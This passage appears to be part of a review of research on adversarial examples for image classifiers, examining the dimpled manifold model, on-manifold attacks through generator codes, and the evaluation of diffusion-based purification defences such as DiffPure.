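The local plane touches the learned surface at the reconstruction x′, but the attack starts from the original image x. Shamir and colleagues use the same plane at both points because they consider x and x′ very close. Their appendix gives the average distance between x and x′, and their online copy of the paper, *The dimpled Manifold Model*, gives the unconstrained adversarial distances.

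| Dataset | Image to reconstruction | Image to adversarial example | Ratio | Reported mean squared error | Minimum implied by the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.1 | 1.01 | 2 | 0.00003 | 0.0056 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.88 | 0.30 | 26 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet | 38.76 | 0.149 | 260 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction differs from the original image by about 36/255 per pixel value and the adversarial example by about 1.4/255, so the reconstruction is about 26 times as far from the original.

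The reported mean squared errors and average distances are inconsistent. The mean squared error is usually the squared distance divided by n, averaged over images, so it can't be less than the square of the average distance, divided by n. The reported values are about 100 to 200 times smaller than that minimum, and the paper does not explain why. If the mean squared errors are right and the distances wrong, the average distance between the reconstructions and the images would be at most about 0.15 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. The MNIST reconstructions would then be closer to the images than the adversarial examples are, but the CIFAR-10 reconstructions could still be nearly twice as far away as the adversarial examples, and the ImageNet ones 26 times as far.

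A large gap between x and x′ matters because a curved surface changes direction from point to point. On a surface that curves like a circle of radius 10, the local plane turns by less than two degrees over a distance of 0.3, but by 45 degrees over a distance of 7.88. Nobody has measured how sharply the surface for photographs curves, so the plane at x′ may or may not be a good approximation near x.

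The gap also affects the effect shares. Shamir and colleagues calculated them by adding the perturbation to x′, although the attack had computed it to mislead the classifier at x. The classifier may respond differently to the perturbation at x′, or even assign x′ to a different class from x.

### What the near-random ratios leave open

Shamir and colleagues point out that their approximation may overestimate k. The plane would then include directions in which natural images do not vary, some of the off-manifold perturbation would count as on-manifold, and the true norm ratio would be higher than the measured one. But a smaller k would also raise the ratio for a random vector. If CIFAR-10 images varied in only 20 directions, a random vector would have a ratio of about 12.4, and the perturbations would have to exceed that to support the model.

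The plane may also lack directions in which natural images do vary. If an autoencoder drops non-robust features, perturbations that use those features will look off-manifold. Training on two classes makes this more likely, because the attacks often turned airplanes into birds or ships, which were not in the CIFAR-10 autoencoder's training data. The ImageNet autoencoder could also have memorised its training images. Its latent size of 3,584 was larger than the number of those images, since the standard ImageNet training set has at most 1,300 photographs per class.

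They also argue that the on-manifold changes look meaningful. When they projected a perturbation that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. On CIFAR-10, one on-manifold part looked like a bird painted over an airplane. These examples suggest that the plane contains some directions that people recognise, but the figures amplify the changes to make them visible. A decoder with a short code also tends to produce smooth, large-scale changes, whatever vector one projects. A fairer test would show people projections of many perturbations and ask them to guess each target class.

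A ratio near the random baseline has two possible explanations. The classifier's gradient may have no particular relation to the image manifold, or the dimpled manifold model may be correct but the estimated plane so inaccurate that it is almost random relative to the true one. If the model held exactly and the plane were accurate, on-manifold attacks would hardly work, because moving perpendicular to the gradient does not bring an image closer to the boundary, as *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) points out. The ratio of 33 on artificial images is much closer to this case than any ratio measured on photographs.

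No one appears to have repeated the projection experiment with a more accurate autoencoder or a range of latent sizes, so the question remains open.

### Tilted boundaries and codimension

Perturbations can also be nearly perpendicular to the data when the decision boundary has no dimples. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) showed this for linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. If the data hardly vary in some direction, tilting the boundary along that direction can bring it close to the data while barely changing the labels.

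In their example, the data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.000001 in another. The boundary is perpendicular to the high-variance direction at a tilt of 0 degrees and parallel to it at 90 degrees. Increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data. But it makes the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary about six times shorter and puts about 98% of that perturbation's squared length in the low-variance direction.

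Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilting to overfitting. In their experiments with support vector machines, a kind of linear classifier, weak regularisation let the boundary tilt to fit individual training images. Strong regularisation moved it towards the boundary midway between the class averages.

A norm ratio well above the random baseline would fit both a tilted boundary and a dimpled one, but the spread of adversarial distances might distinguish them. With a flat, tilted boundary, images deep inside a class should be harder to attack than images near where the boundary crosses the data. In the dimpled manifold model, all images should be about equally close to the boundary. Shamir and colleagues state that the distances are very similar, but their tables give only averages.

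The two theories also differ on what adversarial training does. Shamir and colleagues expect it to deepen the dimples. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that it removes the tilt, which would keep perturbations close to the image manifold. In its experiments, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to their projections onto a learned surface.

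Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise the codimension, the number of directions perpendicular to the manifold. A classifier can label the whole manifold correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and a higher codimension gives more directions in which this can happen. They also prove that balls around a fixed number of training images cover a fraction of the manifold's neighbourhood that shrinks to zero as the codimension grows.

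They tested the idea on two concentric circles, one for each class, in spaces of increasing dimension. Networks became less robust on average as the codimension grew, but a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training point remained robust. High codimension therefore does not make adversarial examples inevitable.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured how many perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circles. The random figures here follow from the geometry:

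| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At a codimension of 500, the adversarial perturbations were nearly perpendicular to the manifold less often than random vectors would be. Their clear preference for perpendicular directions at low codimension can be explained by the geometry, because the shortest path between the two circles is perpendicular to both. Even a sensible classifier would show this preference at a codimension of 1. The experiment therefore supports the claim that perturbations are nearly perpendicular, but not the claim that networks exploit off-manifold directions in particular.

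### Controls for a new study

A new projection study should report the measured norm ratio divided by the random ratio. For Shamir and colleagues, the result is 0.53 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.85 on ImageNet, where 1 means no preference for on- or off-manifold directions. The random ratio should use the number of independent directions in the local plane, which may be less than k. Attacks confined to the plane should be compared with the same attack, at the same step size, in random planes of equal dimension.

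Random planes are an imperfect comparison because a decoder's plane consists mostly of smooth patterns, and a classifier may respond to these differently than to noise. Godfrey and colleagues caution that attacks may succeed more often in particular subspaces than in random ones. Researchers could also test a plane made of the k smoothest wave patterns, which requires no training images. If it gives the same ratio as the autoencoder's plane, the result probably reflects smoothness rather than the image manifold.

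The plane needs a positive control. One can shift a photograph by a fraction of a pixel or brighten it slightly, scale the change to the length of a typical adversarial perturbation, and project it onto the plane. Most of this change should lie in the plane, giving a ratio close to 1. If the ratio is close to that of a random perturbation, the plane does not capture ordinary variation, and a high ratio for adversarial perturbations would not show that they leave the image manifold.

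The study should also give the reconstruction error and the adversarial distance for each image in the same norm. If the reconstruction error is larger, researchers can repeat the attack from x′, where the plane touches the learned surface. This removes the mismatch between x and x′, but the result then applies to reconstructed images. Comparing the planes at x′ and at nearby points on the surface would show how quickly the plane's direction changes.

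Finally, researchers should train the autoencoder on every class that an attack can target, and repeat the measurement with several latent sizes and with autoencoders trained on separate halves of the data. The norm ratio normally falls as the latent size k grows, even for random vectors, so it is only meaningful relative to the baseline. If two autoencoders reconstruct photographs equally well but their planes point in very different directions, neither plane can be taken as the direction of the image manifold.

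## Searching for adversarial examples on the learned surface

Researchers can restrict the search for adversarial examples to the learned surface. They change an image's latent code, decode the result and check whether the classifier gets it wrong. If the learned surface matched the image manifold, every error found this way would be an error on a possible natural image. These searches find errors even on artificial data whose true surface is known exactly. For photographs, nobody has established how many of the errors come from the classifier and how many from the generator.

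### Codes instead of pixels

Let F be a classifier, y the correct label and L a penalty for wrong answers. An ordinary attack looks for the δ that maximises L(F(x + δ), y) while no pixel value changes by more than ε. A search on the surface starts from the image's code z and solves

maximise L(F(g(z + ζ)), y) subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η,

where g is the decoder and ζ the change to the code. Every candidate g(z + ζ) lies on the learned surface. Unlike an attack confined to the flat local plane, the search follows the surface as it curves.

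A code search adjusts only k values instead of adjusting each of the n pixel values separately. Changing one code value may affect the whole picture, for example by thickening every stroke of a digit.

The limit ε directly restricts the change to the picture, but the effect of η depends on the decoder. If a decoder first multiplied each code by ten, the surface would stay the same, but any given η would allow a change ten times as large. Values of η are therefore not comparable across generators, and the success rate of a code search cannot be fairly compared with that of a pixel attack.

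The search also starts from the reconstruction g(z), not x. If the classifier errs before any perturbation (ζ = 0), the reconstruction caused the error, so studies should report accuracy on unperturbed reconstructions too.

### Label drift

A small ε usually keeps the correct label from changing. Moving along the surface gives no such assurance, as when an on-manifold attack by Shamir and colleagues turned a 7 into a 9. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore count an altered image x̃ as an on-manifold adversarial example only if F(x̃) ≠ y but

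p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′,

where p is the true distribution. The original label must still be the most probable one.

This condition can change an argument's conclusion. Tsipras and colleagues argued that on some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In a simplified version of their example, one coordinate matches the label 90% of the time, and another is drawn from a Gaussian centred on 3 for one class and −3 for the other. An attacker who is allowed to shift the second coordinate by 6 can make an input from one class look like a typical member of the other. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz and colleagues point out that the shifted input most probably belongs to the other class, so a classifier is right to change its answer.

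Nobody knows p(y | x̃) for photographs, so researchers guard against label drift indirectly. With artificial data, they can fix the class and vary everything else. With real data, they can train a separate generator for each class, so that a search starting from a 5 stays on the surface learned for 5s. This protection depends on how good the generator is, because a poor model of 5s may also produce shapes that people would read as 6s. The weakest guard is to use one generator for all classes and keep η small.

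### Concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues ran such a search on their concentric spheres, which need no generator. The two classes were spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the centre, so it stayed on its sphere and its label could not change.

A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made errors too rarely for random testing to find any in 20 million new points. Yet errors on the inner sphere were close to almost every point. The search found them at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

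This is possible because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Nearly all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, whichever direction one calls north. The most isolated way to arrange a given area of errors is as a cap around one pole, and even a cap of small area must reach almost to the equator. For an error rate μ, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

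Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With n = 500, this gives 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit.

Errors are avoidable on this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. This network makes no errors if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. It met this condition when trained on unlimited data. With a million training points, 325 of the coefficients were outside the range, although the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰.

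The spheres experiment shows that on-manifold adversarial examples can exist without any flaw in a generator. But the spheres' surface has 499 dimensions, far more than most estimates for photographs. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their search found no errors. It may have missed some, but the explanation for the spheres may not apply to images that vary in only 20 or 30 ways.

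### Letters with a known surface

FONTS, the artificial dataset of Stutz and colleagues, is closer to real images. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated, and drawn at 28 by 28 pixels. The drawing program is differentiable, so it can serve as a perfect decoder. The search keeps the letter and typeface fixed and adjusts the six numbers that control the transformation.

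Stutz and colleagues found transformed letters that the classifier misread, though they report that these were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also searched the true surface for the point nearest to each ordinary adversarial example and nearly always got back the original letter, so the perturbation had left the surface almost at right angles.

As with the local-plane measurements, the result should be compared with that for a random vector. The surface around a given letter has six dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so a random perturbation would typically have 99.6% of its length perpendicular to the surface. The result confirms that ordinary adversarial examples leave the surface, but it doesn't show that attacks move off it more than random perturbations do.

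### Digits, clothes and faces

For real images, Stutz and colleagues trained one VAE-GAN per class. A VAE-GAN is a variational autoencoder whose decoder is also trained to fool a discriminator. The images were handwritten digits from EMNIST, pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and CelebA faces labelled male or female. Each code had ten values, and the search could change each value by up to η = 0.3, which is about a third of its standard deviation because the codes roughly follow a standard Gaussian. The search also kept every value between −2 and 2, the range that contained most of the decoder's training codes.

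Most of the changes the search found were meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. On CelebA, however, most of the altered faces were not very realistic, because the VAE-GANs modelled faces poorly.

Stutz and colleagues then used these searches in training, replacing training images at each step with decoded images that were difficult for the current classifier. On FONTS, this on-manifold adversarial training reduced test errors considerably, especially when there were few training images, and a learned surface worked almost as well as the true one. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, where the surfaces were harder to learn. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, searching over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the benefit without any generator and worked better than applying the same transformations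 at random.

With one VAE-GAN for all classes, some digits still changed into others even when η was reduced to 0.1. Training on these images gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training, presumably because this label drift made some of the labels wrong.

### Whether on-manifold errors are ordinary errors

Stutz and colleagues claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake that a classifier makes on new test images. They argue that these examples can occur under the data distribution, whereas ordinary adversarial examples cannot. If so, anything that reduces test errors should also make on-manifold examples harder to find.

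To check this, they trained five classifiers at each of several training-set sizes, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of the code search fell together. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed, except for classifiers trained on such attacks. The pattern also appeared with other network designs and other attacks, though less clearly when the attacker had no access to the target classifier.

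This is good evidence that more data helps with both kinds of error. It is weaker evidence that the errors found are on natural images, because the relationship also held on CelebA, where most of the examples looked unrealistic, and with the shared VAE-GAN, where labels drifted. A better classifier may be more accurate on any moderately changed image, natural or not.

Test error and on-manifold robustness are also different quantities. Test error is the chance that a random image is misclassified, while an on-manifold attack's success rate is the chance that an error lies within the permitted perturbation of a random image. On the spheres, test error was too small to measure, but the success rate was close to 1. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) shows that, for linear classifiers, the error caused by attacks that preserve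 the true label equals ordinary test error only as the permitted perturbation shrinks to zero, and rises to 100% as it grows. So even if all on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, a low test error doesn't imply that they are hard to find.

### ImageNet photographs on an exact surface

The gap between the photographs and a learned surface may account for part of any result. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, removed this gap by replacing each photograph with a similar image on the surface. They trained StyleGAN, a GAN that turns a style code into an image, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For each photograph x, they searched for the style code w whose image g(w) was most similar to x, judged by pixel differences and a measure of perceptual similarity. The resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, consists of these images g(w),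 which all lie exactly on StyleGAN's surface.

They trained classifiers on these images with pixel attacks (ε = 4/255), code attacks (η = 0.02), or both. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The test attacks took 50 steps.

| Training | Projected images | Projected images, pixel attack | Projected images, code attack | Original photographs | Original photographs, pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
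| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 | 71.1 | 37.3 |
| Code attacks, one step | 80.8 | 0.0 | 20.2 | 79.2 | 0.2 |
| Code attacks, five steps | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 | 73.9 | 0.4 |
| Both | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 | 74.7 | 34.6 |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other, and practically none when the training used code attacks. Dual manifold adversarial training, which combines the two, came within about a percentage point of pixel training under this pixel attack and was nearly five points more accurate on unaltered images. But against code attacks it was seven points worse than training on five-step code attacks alone.

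The combined method also improved accuracy against seven kinds of attack not used in training. Accuracy rose from 19.8% with pixel training to 31.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and from 42.0% to 51.4% under an attack with a Euclidean limit. The smallest gain was about one percentage point, against an attack that adds striped patterns.

These results complicate the claim that on-manifold robustness is just generalisation. One-step code training gave the highest accuracy on unaltered images, but five-step training gave more resistance to code attacks. Pixel training gave slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training but more resistance to code attacks. Accuracy and resistance to code attacks can therefore move in opposite directions when the training method changes, even if they improve together with more data.

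### Two approximations of the surface

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, compared two ways of approximating the image manifold. The first searches the codes of a generator that receives the class as an input, which is meant to preserve the label. The second, which needs no generator, lets the attacker change the original photograph only along the directions in which the training images of a class vary most, within a Euclidean limit.

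The generator can represent a curved surface, but its images may differ greatly from the original. The principal directions give only a flat approximation of the surface, but they introduce no reconstruction error, and the usual limits on pixel changes still apply.

With generators, the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were as follows, again as accuracy in per cent:

| Training | MNIST | MNIST, pixel attack | MNIST, code attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixel attack | CIFAR-10, code attack |
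|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 91.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Pixel attacks | 98.7 | 95.5 | 15.5 | 80.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 |
| Code attacks | 98.6 | 2.1 | 96.8 | 78.9 | 3.2 | 26.7 |
| Both | 98.5 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 79.2 | 49.8 | 28.5 |

Each kind of training again failed against the other kind of attack. The paper's ImageNet figures repeat those of Lin and colleagues almost exactly, so they add no independent evidence. On CIFAR-10, code training reduced ordinary accuracy by about 13 points, although Stutz and colleagues and Lin and colleagues had both found that it improved accuracy. Poor generated images, label drift or too large an η could each explain this.

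Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than ordinary ones. The generator results cannot support this, because the comparison depends on the choice of η and ε, and on MNIST the pixel attack was stronger. The principal directions allow a fairer test because both attacks can use the same Euclidean limit and the same number of directions. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 12% accurate when attacks used the 500 highest-variance directions and 22% accurate when they used the 500 lowest.

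If the highest-variance directions approximate the manifold, this result counts against the dimpled manifold model, in which moving off the manifold is the easiest way to fool a classifier. But these directions are also the smoothest patterns, so the classifier may just be more sensitive to smooth changes. For an adversarially trained classifier, the paper's reported accuracies are 58.74% for the lowest-variance directions and 66.43% for the highest, which contradicts its conclusion. The two figures may have been swapped.

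The two approximations mostly agree about direction, since the generator attacks also concentrated on high-variance directions. Xiao and colleagues explain why with a Gaussian model. Suppose the images of a class have variance λ in some direction. A displacement u from the average adds u²/(2λ) to the loss, here the negative log-density, and a linear decoder multiplies the code value for that direction by √λ. If one direction has variance 1 and another has variance 0.01, and the image starts one standard deviation from the average in each, moving the image outwards by 0.1 adds 0.105 to the loss in the first direction and 1.5 in the second. Moving the code outwards by 0.1 adds 0.105 in both.

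A pixel attack therefore concentrates on low-variance directions, while a code attack moves the image farther in high-variance ones. This could explain why training on one kind of attack doesn't protect against the other. But the loss in this model measures how improbable an image is, not whether a classifier mislabels it, so the explanation may not hold for real networks.

### Whether the errors come from the generator

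The main objection to all these searches is that they may find flaws in the generator. They look for images that the classifier gets wrong, and a badly drawn image may cause an error more easily than a natural one. Such an error is weak evidence about natural images, because no camera would produce the image. Stutz and colleagues show one such image, an irregular "A", and acknowledge that their examples do not always lie on the true manifold.

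One response is to use datasets whose points lie exactly on a known surface. This works for the spheres and for FONTS, where the search can only produce points that belong to the data. It works less well for On-Manifold ImageNet. Its images lie exactly on StyleGAN's surface, but the search moves to other points on that surface, and nothing guarantees that these look natural. In the published version of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, the surface uses an extended set of style codes, which makes photographs easier to match but also allows combinations that StyleGAN's training may never have covered. The search could also change an image's true class, because the surface covers all ten classes and only the small η limits the change.

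The accuracy on original photographs is better evidence that code training has a real benefit. One-step code training reached 79.2%, against 67.2% for ordinary training. But both classifiers were trained only on projected images, so some of the gain may come from learning to ignore projection artefacts. A classifier trained on the original photographs would be a fairer comparison. Lin and colleagues also could not test code attacks on the original photographs, because these have no exact codes.

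The objection is much weaker when the generator's images are the subject of study. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise AI-generated images. The attacks alter a diffusion model's initial noise, so they produce the kind of images the classifier must recognise. Training on these images improved generalisation substantially more than training on pixel attacks did.

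With photographs, researchers can at least estimate how much the generator contributes to the errors. If random changes to the codes within the same η cause nearly as many errors as the search does, the classifier probably performs poorly on the generator's images in general. People who don't know the original label should also classify the successful examples and judge whether they look natural.

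### Errors that the surface excludes

Searching only on the surface also misses some errors. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that a surface of at most k dimensions often misses the misclassified images close to a photograph. Reconstruction error makes this worse. The FLUX.1 autoencoder typically changes each pixel value by about 7/255, so a reconstruction may exceed a per-pixel limit of 8/255 before the search has changed anything.

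Khine and colleagues avoid reconstruction error by decoding two codes and adding the difference between the resulting images to the original photograph. They prove that these differences form a set of at most 2k dimensions, which they present as a larger space to search. But for a given photograph, one of the two codes is always its own, so the search still covers at most k dimensions. The altered images lie on a copy of the learned surface, shifted to pass through the photograph. They keep the photograph's fine detail but are no longer on the original surface.

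In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) search the codes of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. They found no principled way to convert a limit on pixel changes into a limit on codes, so they penalise large pixel changes after decoding. The resulting changes were mostly smooth and large-scale. Such a search can easily miss errors that depend on fine detail, even natural detail such as the texture of fur. Even if the search finds no errors near a photograph, the classifier may be wrong about natural images that the decoder cannot produce.

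## Passing inputs through the model before classification

Purification passes every input through a generative model before classification, which is meant to move adversarial examples back to the image manifold. It also tests how well the model represents natural images, because an inaccurate model may leave part of the perturbation in place or damage the picture. But the results are hard to interpret. Robust accuracy may be high only because the attack was weak, or low because of perturbations along the manifold, which even a perfect model should keep.

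### From autoencoders to diffusion models

*MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders as detectors, which reject inputs that seem far from normal images, and as a "reformer", which reconstructs the rest to move them towards the manifold. The attacker in its threat model knows the classifier's weights but not those of the autoencoders. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) disputed MagNet's robustness. Keeping the autoencoders secret offers limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

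In *PixelDefend*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) used the autoregressive model PixelCNN to return inputs to regions of high probability. They found that PixelCNN easily detected perturbations that lowered an image's probability, but not those that raised it. Defense-GAN uses a GAN instead. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this defense as sampling clean images close to the adversarial ones. The classifier then receives only images that the generator can produce, but may still misclassify some of them.

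*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, misleading or random, so attacks that follow them fail even though adversarial examples exist. The paper's attack reduced PixelDefend's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46% to 9%. One of the paper's attack methods, often called BPDA, runs the purifier as usual but replaces it with a simpler function when calculating the gradient. The simplest choice is a function that returns its input unchanged.

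*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The noise should mask the adversarial perturbation, but too much would also destroy the content of the image. For CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. This gives the noise a standard deviation of about 0.16 per pixel value, roughly five times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) describes a similar method that "gradually projects an adversarial image to a classifiable natural image".

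### Successive evaluations of DiffPure

Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. This is close to the 73.71% of the top RobustBench entry, although DiffPure's classifier had no adversarial training. Later evaluations found much lower robust accuracy for DiffPure.

An attacker needs the gradient of the whole process, including every denoising step, but storing the intermediate results takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them by calculating the gradient with a numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023) found in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that the solver's gradients were poor. They instead calculated the gradient directly through a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps.

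Their attack, PGD+EOT, takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's loss and averages the gradient over several random draws of the noise at each step. It reduced robust accuracy to 74.38% with the adjoint method and to 46.84% with the new gradients. The choice of attack mattered too, since AutoAttack, the standard ensemble of attacks, reduced robust accuracy only to 63.60% with the new gradients. For the guided diffusion method, robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD+EOT.

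In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) recomputed intermediate results to save memory, which let them use the gradient of the full process. With 200 attack steps and 20 draws per step, they measured 45.83% on 512 test images. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, so this kind of attack had stopped improving.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, changed what the attacker knows. DiffPure draws random noise before denoising and again at each denoising step. They gave the attacker the exact values of these draws:

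| Draws known to the attacker | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

Liu and colleagues used a version of DiffPure with a smaller diffusion network, so the 16.80% should be compared with the 47.27% in the same table. The same attack left DiffPure's own network with 55.96% when the draws were unknown. The attack was fairly short, with 20 steps and 10 draws per step. With 200 steps and 20 draws per step, the figures for unknown draws fell from 47.27% to 41.02% for the smaller network and from 55.96% to 48.93% for DiffPure's own.

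### The dispute about randomness

A defender who draws fresh noise for every input can normally keep the attacker from knowing it, so Liu and colleagues consider randomness a real source of robustness. They also searched for perturbations that would work against 128 known sets of draws at once. These raised the classifier's loss much less than perturbations made for a single set, so knowing all the possible sets helped the attacker less than knowing the one in use.

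Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, count as genuine robustness only the accuracy that remains when the random draws are fixed and known to the attacker. They attribute the rest to gradient masking, in which an attack fails because it has no useful gradient to follow. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they measured 71.9% accuracy under an attack that did not average over draws, 59.3% when it averaged over 15 draws, and 23.7% with fixed draws. On ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 4/255 and a weaker attack based on BPDA, the corresponding figures were 63.7%, 59.0% and 29.5%.

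To explain the difference, they model the harmful perturbations of a given length as a cap on a sphere. In this model, a perturbation fools the classifier if its component along one adversarial direction exceeds a threshold. When they gradually turned random perturbations towards an adversarial one, the accuracy of the classifier without purification dropped sharply along the way, as the cap model predicts. With purification, each set of random draws has its own adversarial direction, so an attack made for one set may fall outside the cap for another.

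The perturbations for two sets of draws had an average cosine similarity of 0.08. The perturbation from the averaged attack had a similarity of 0.17 with the perturbation for the draws used in the test. Liu and Wei take this as evidence that averaging gives the attacker a poor gradient.

But a perfect gradient might not help much. If the best perturbations for any two draws have a similarity of 0.08, no single direction can have an average similarity above √0.08, or about 0.28, with them. Suppose fooling the classifier under one set of draws requires a displacement of 0.3, and 16 equally likely sets have perpendicular adversarial directions. A perturbation that works for all 16 must then have length √16 × 0.3 = 1.2. The difficulty in this example comes from the geometry, so exact gradients would not remove it. Real classifiers have more than one adversarial direction, so a better attack may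 still exist.

Robust accuracy with unknown draws can also overstate protection if an attacker can try repeatedly. If a perturbed image fools the classifier under 30% of draws, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The result with fixed draws is a better test of the stand-in, because it shows whether a fixed mapping from images to images removes perturbations. With unknown draws, an attack could fail simply because the noise is unpredictable. The 23.7% with fixed draws is still well above the 0% that Liu and colleagues measured without purification, so some of DiffPure's protection doesn't depend on secret noise.

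### Purified images move away from the original

Liu and Wei tested whether purification restores the clean image. They attacked CIFAR-10 images and measured the average Euclidean distance to the originals before and after purification. With DDPM sampling, which adds fresh noise at each denoising step, the distance rose from 1.077 to 3.641. It rose from 1.149 to 3.078 when they left out the initial noise, and from 1.080 to 2.810 with DDIM sampling, which adds no noise during denoising.

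A distance of 3.641 corresponds to a typical change of about 17/255 per pixel value, twice the attack limit. The images also became less similar in structure, so the change was more than a slight shift of the picture. Random noise of the same size as the attack led to almost the same final distance, so most of the change came from purification itself. Purification moved images closer to the original only when the disturbance was much larger. For example, it reduced the distance from 8.0 to 5.3 for images with random noise.

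These measurements show that DiffPure does not restore the original image, but it may still move inputs towards the image manifold. A photograph of the same cat with slightly different fur could be just as natural as the original and 3.6 away from it. Denoising can approximate projection to the nearest point of the manifold, but DiffPure first displaces the image by about 9 in a random direction, and the natural image nearest to the displaced one may not be the original.

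Liu and Wei also used FID to compare the set of purified adversarial images with clean ones. Purification lowered FID, as expected if it made the images more natural, but FID did not track robust accuracy. The table gives their results for different numbers of noise steps, with the draws fixed. The compression rate measures how much purification shrinks small differences between inputs.

| Sampling | Noise steps | FID | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
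|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 20 | 0.198 | 0.420 | 1.0% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.140 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.139 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| No initial noise | 20 | 0.150 | 0.355 | 3.5% |
| No initial noise | 100 | 0.184 | 0.195 | 34.9% |
| No initial noise | 150 | 0.201 | 0.177 | 43.0% |
| DDIM | 20 | 0.225 | 0.499 | 0.4% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.145 | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.148 | 0.241 | 15.6% |

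Without the initial noise, FID got worse between 20 and 150 steps while robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. At 100 steps, DDPM and DDIM had nearly the same FID, but DDPM's robust accuracy was more than twice as high.

A good purifier need not be the best available model of natural images. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model specifically for purification, training it to remove adversarial perturbations as well as Gaussian noise. Robust accuracy when the attacker did not know the random draws rose from 47.27% to 51.46%, but the FID of newly generated images worsened from 3.2 to 5.2. Li and colleagues trained a model to turn noisy adversarial images into clean ones and gained 4.4 percentage points on average over DiffPure.

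### Compression and projection

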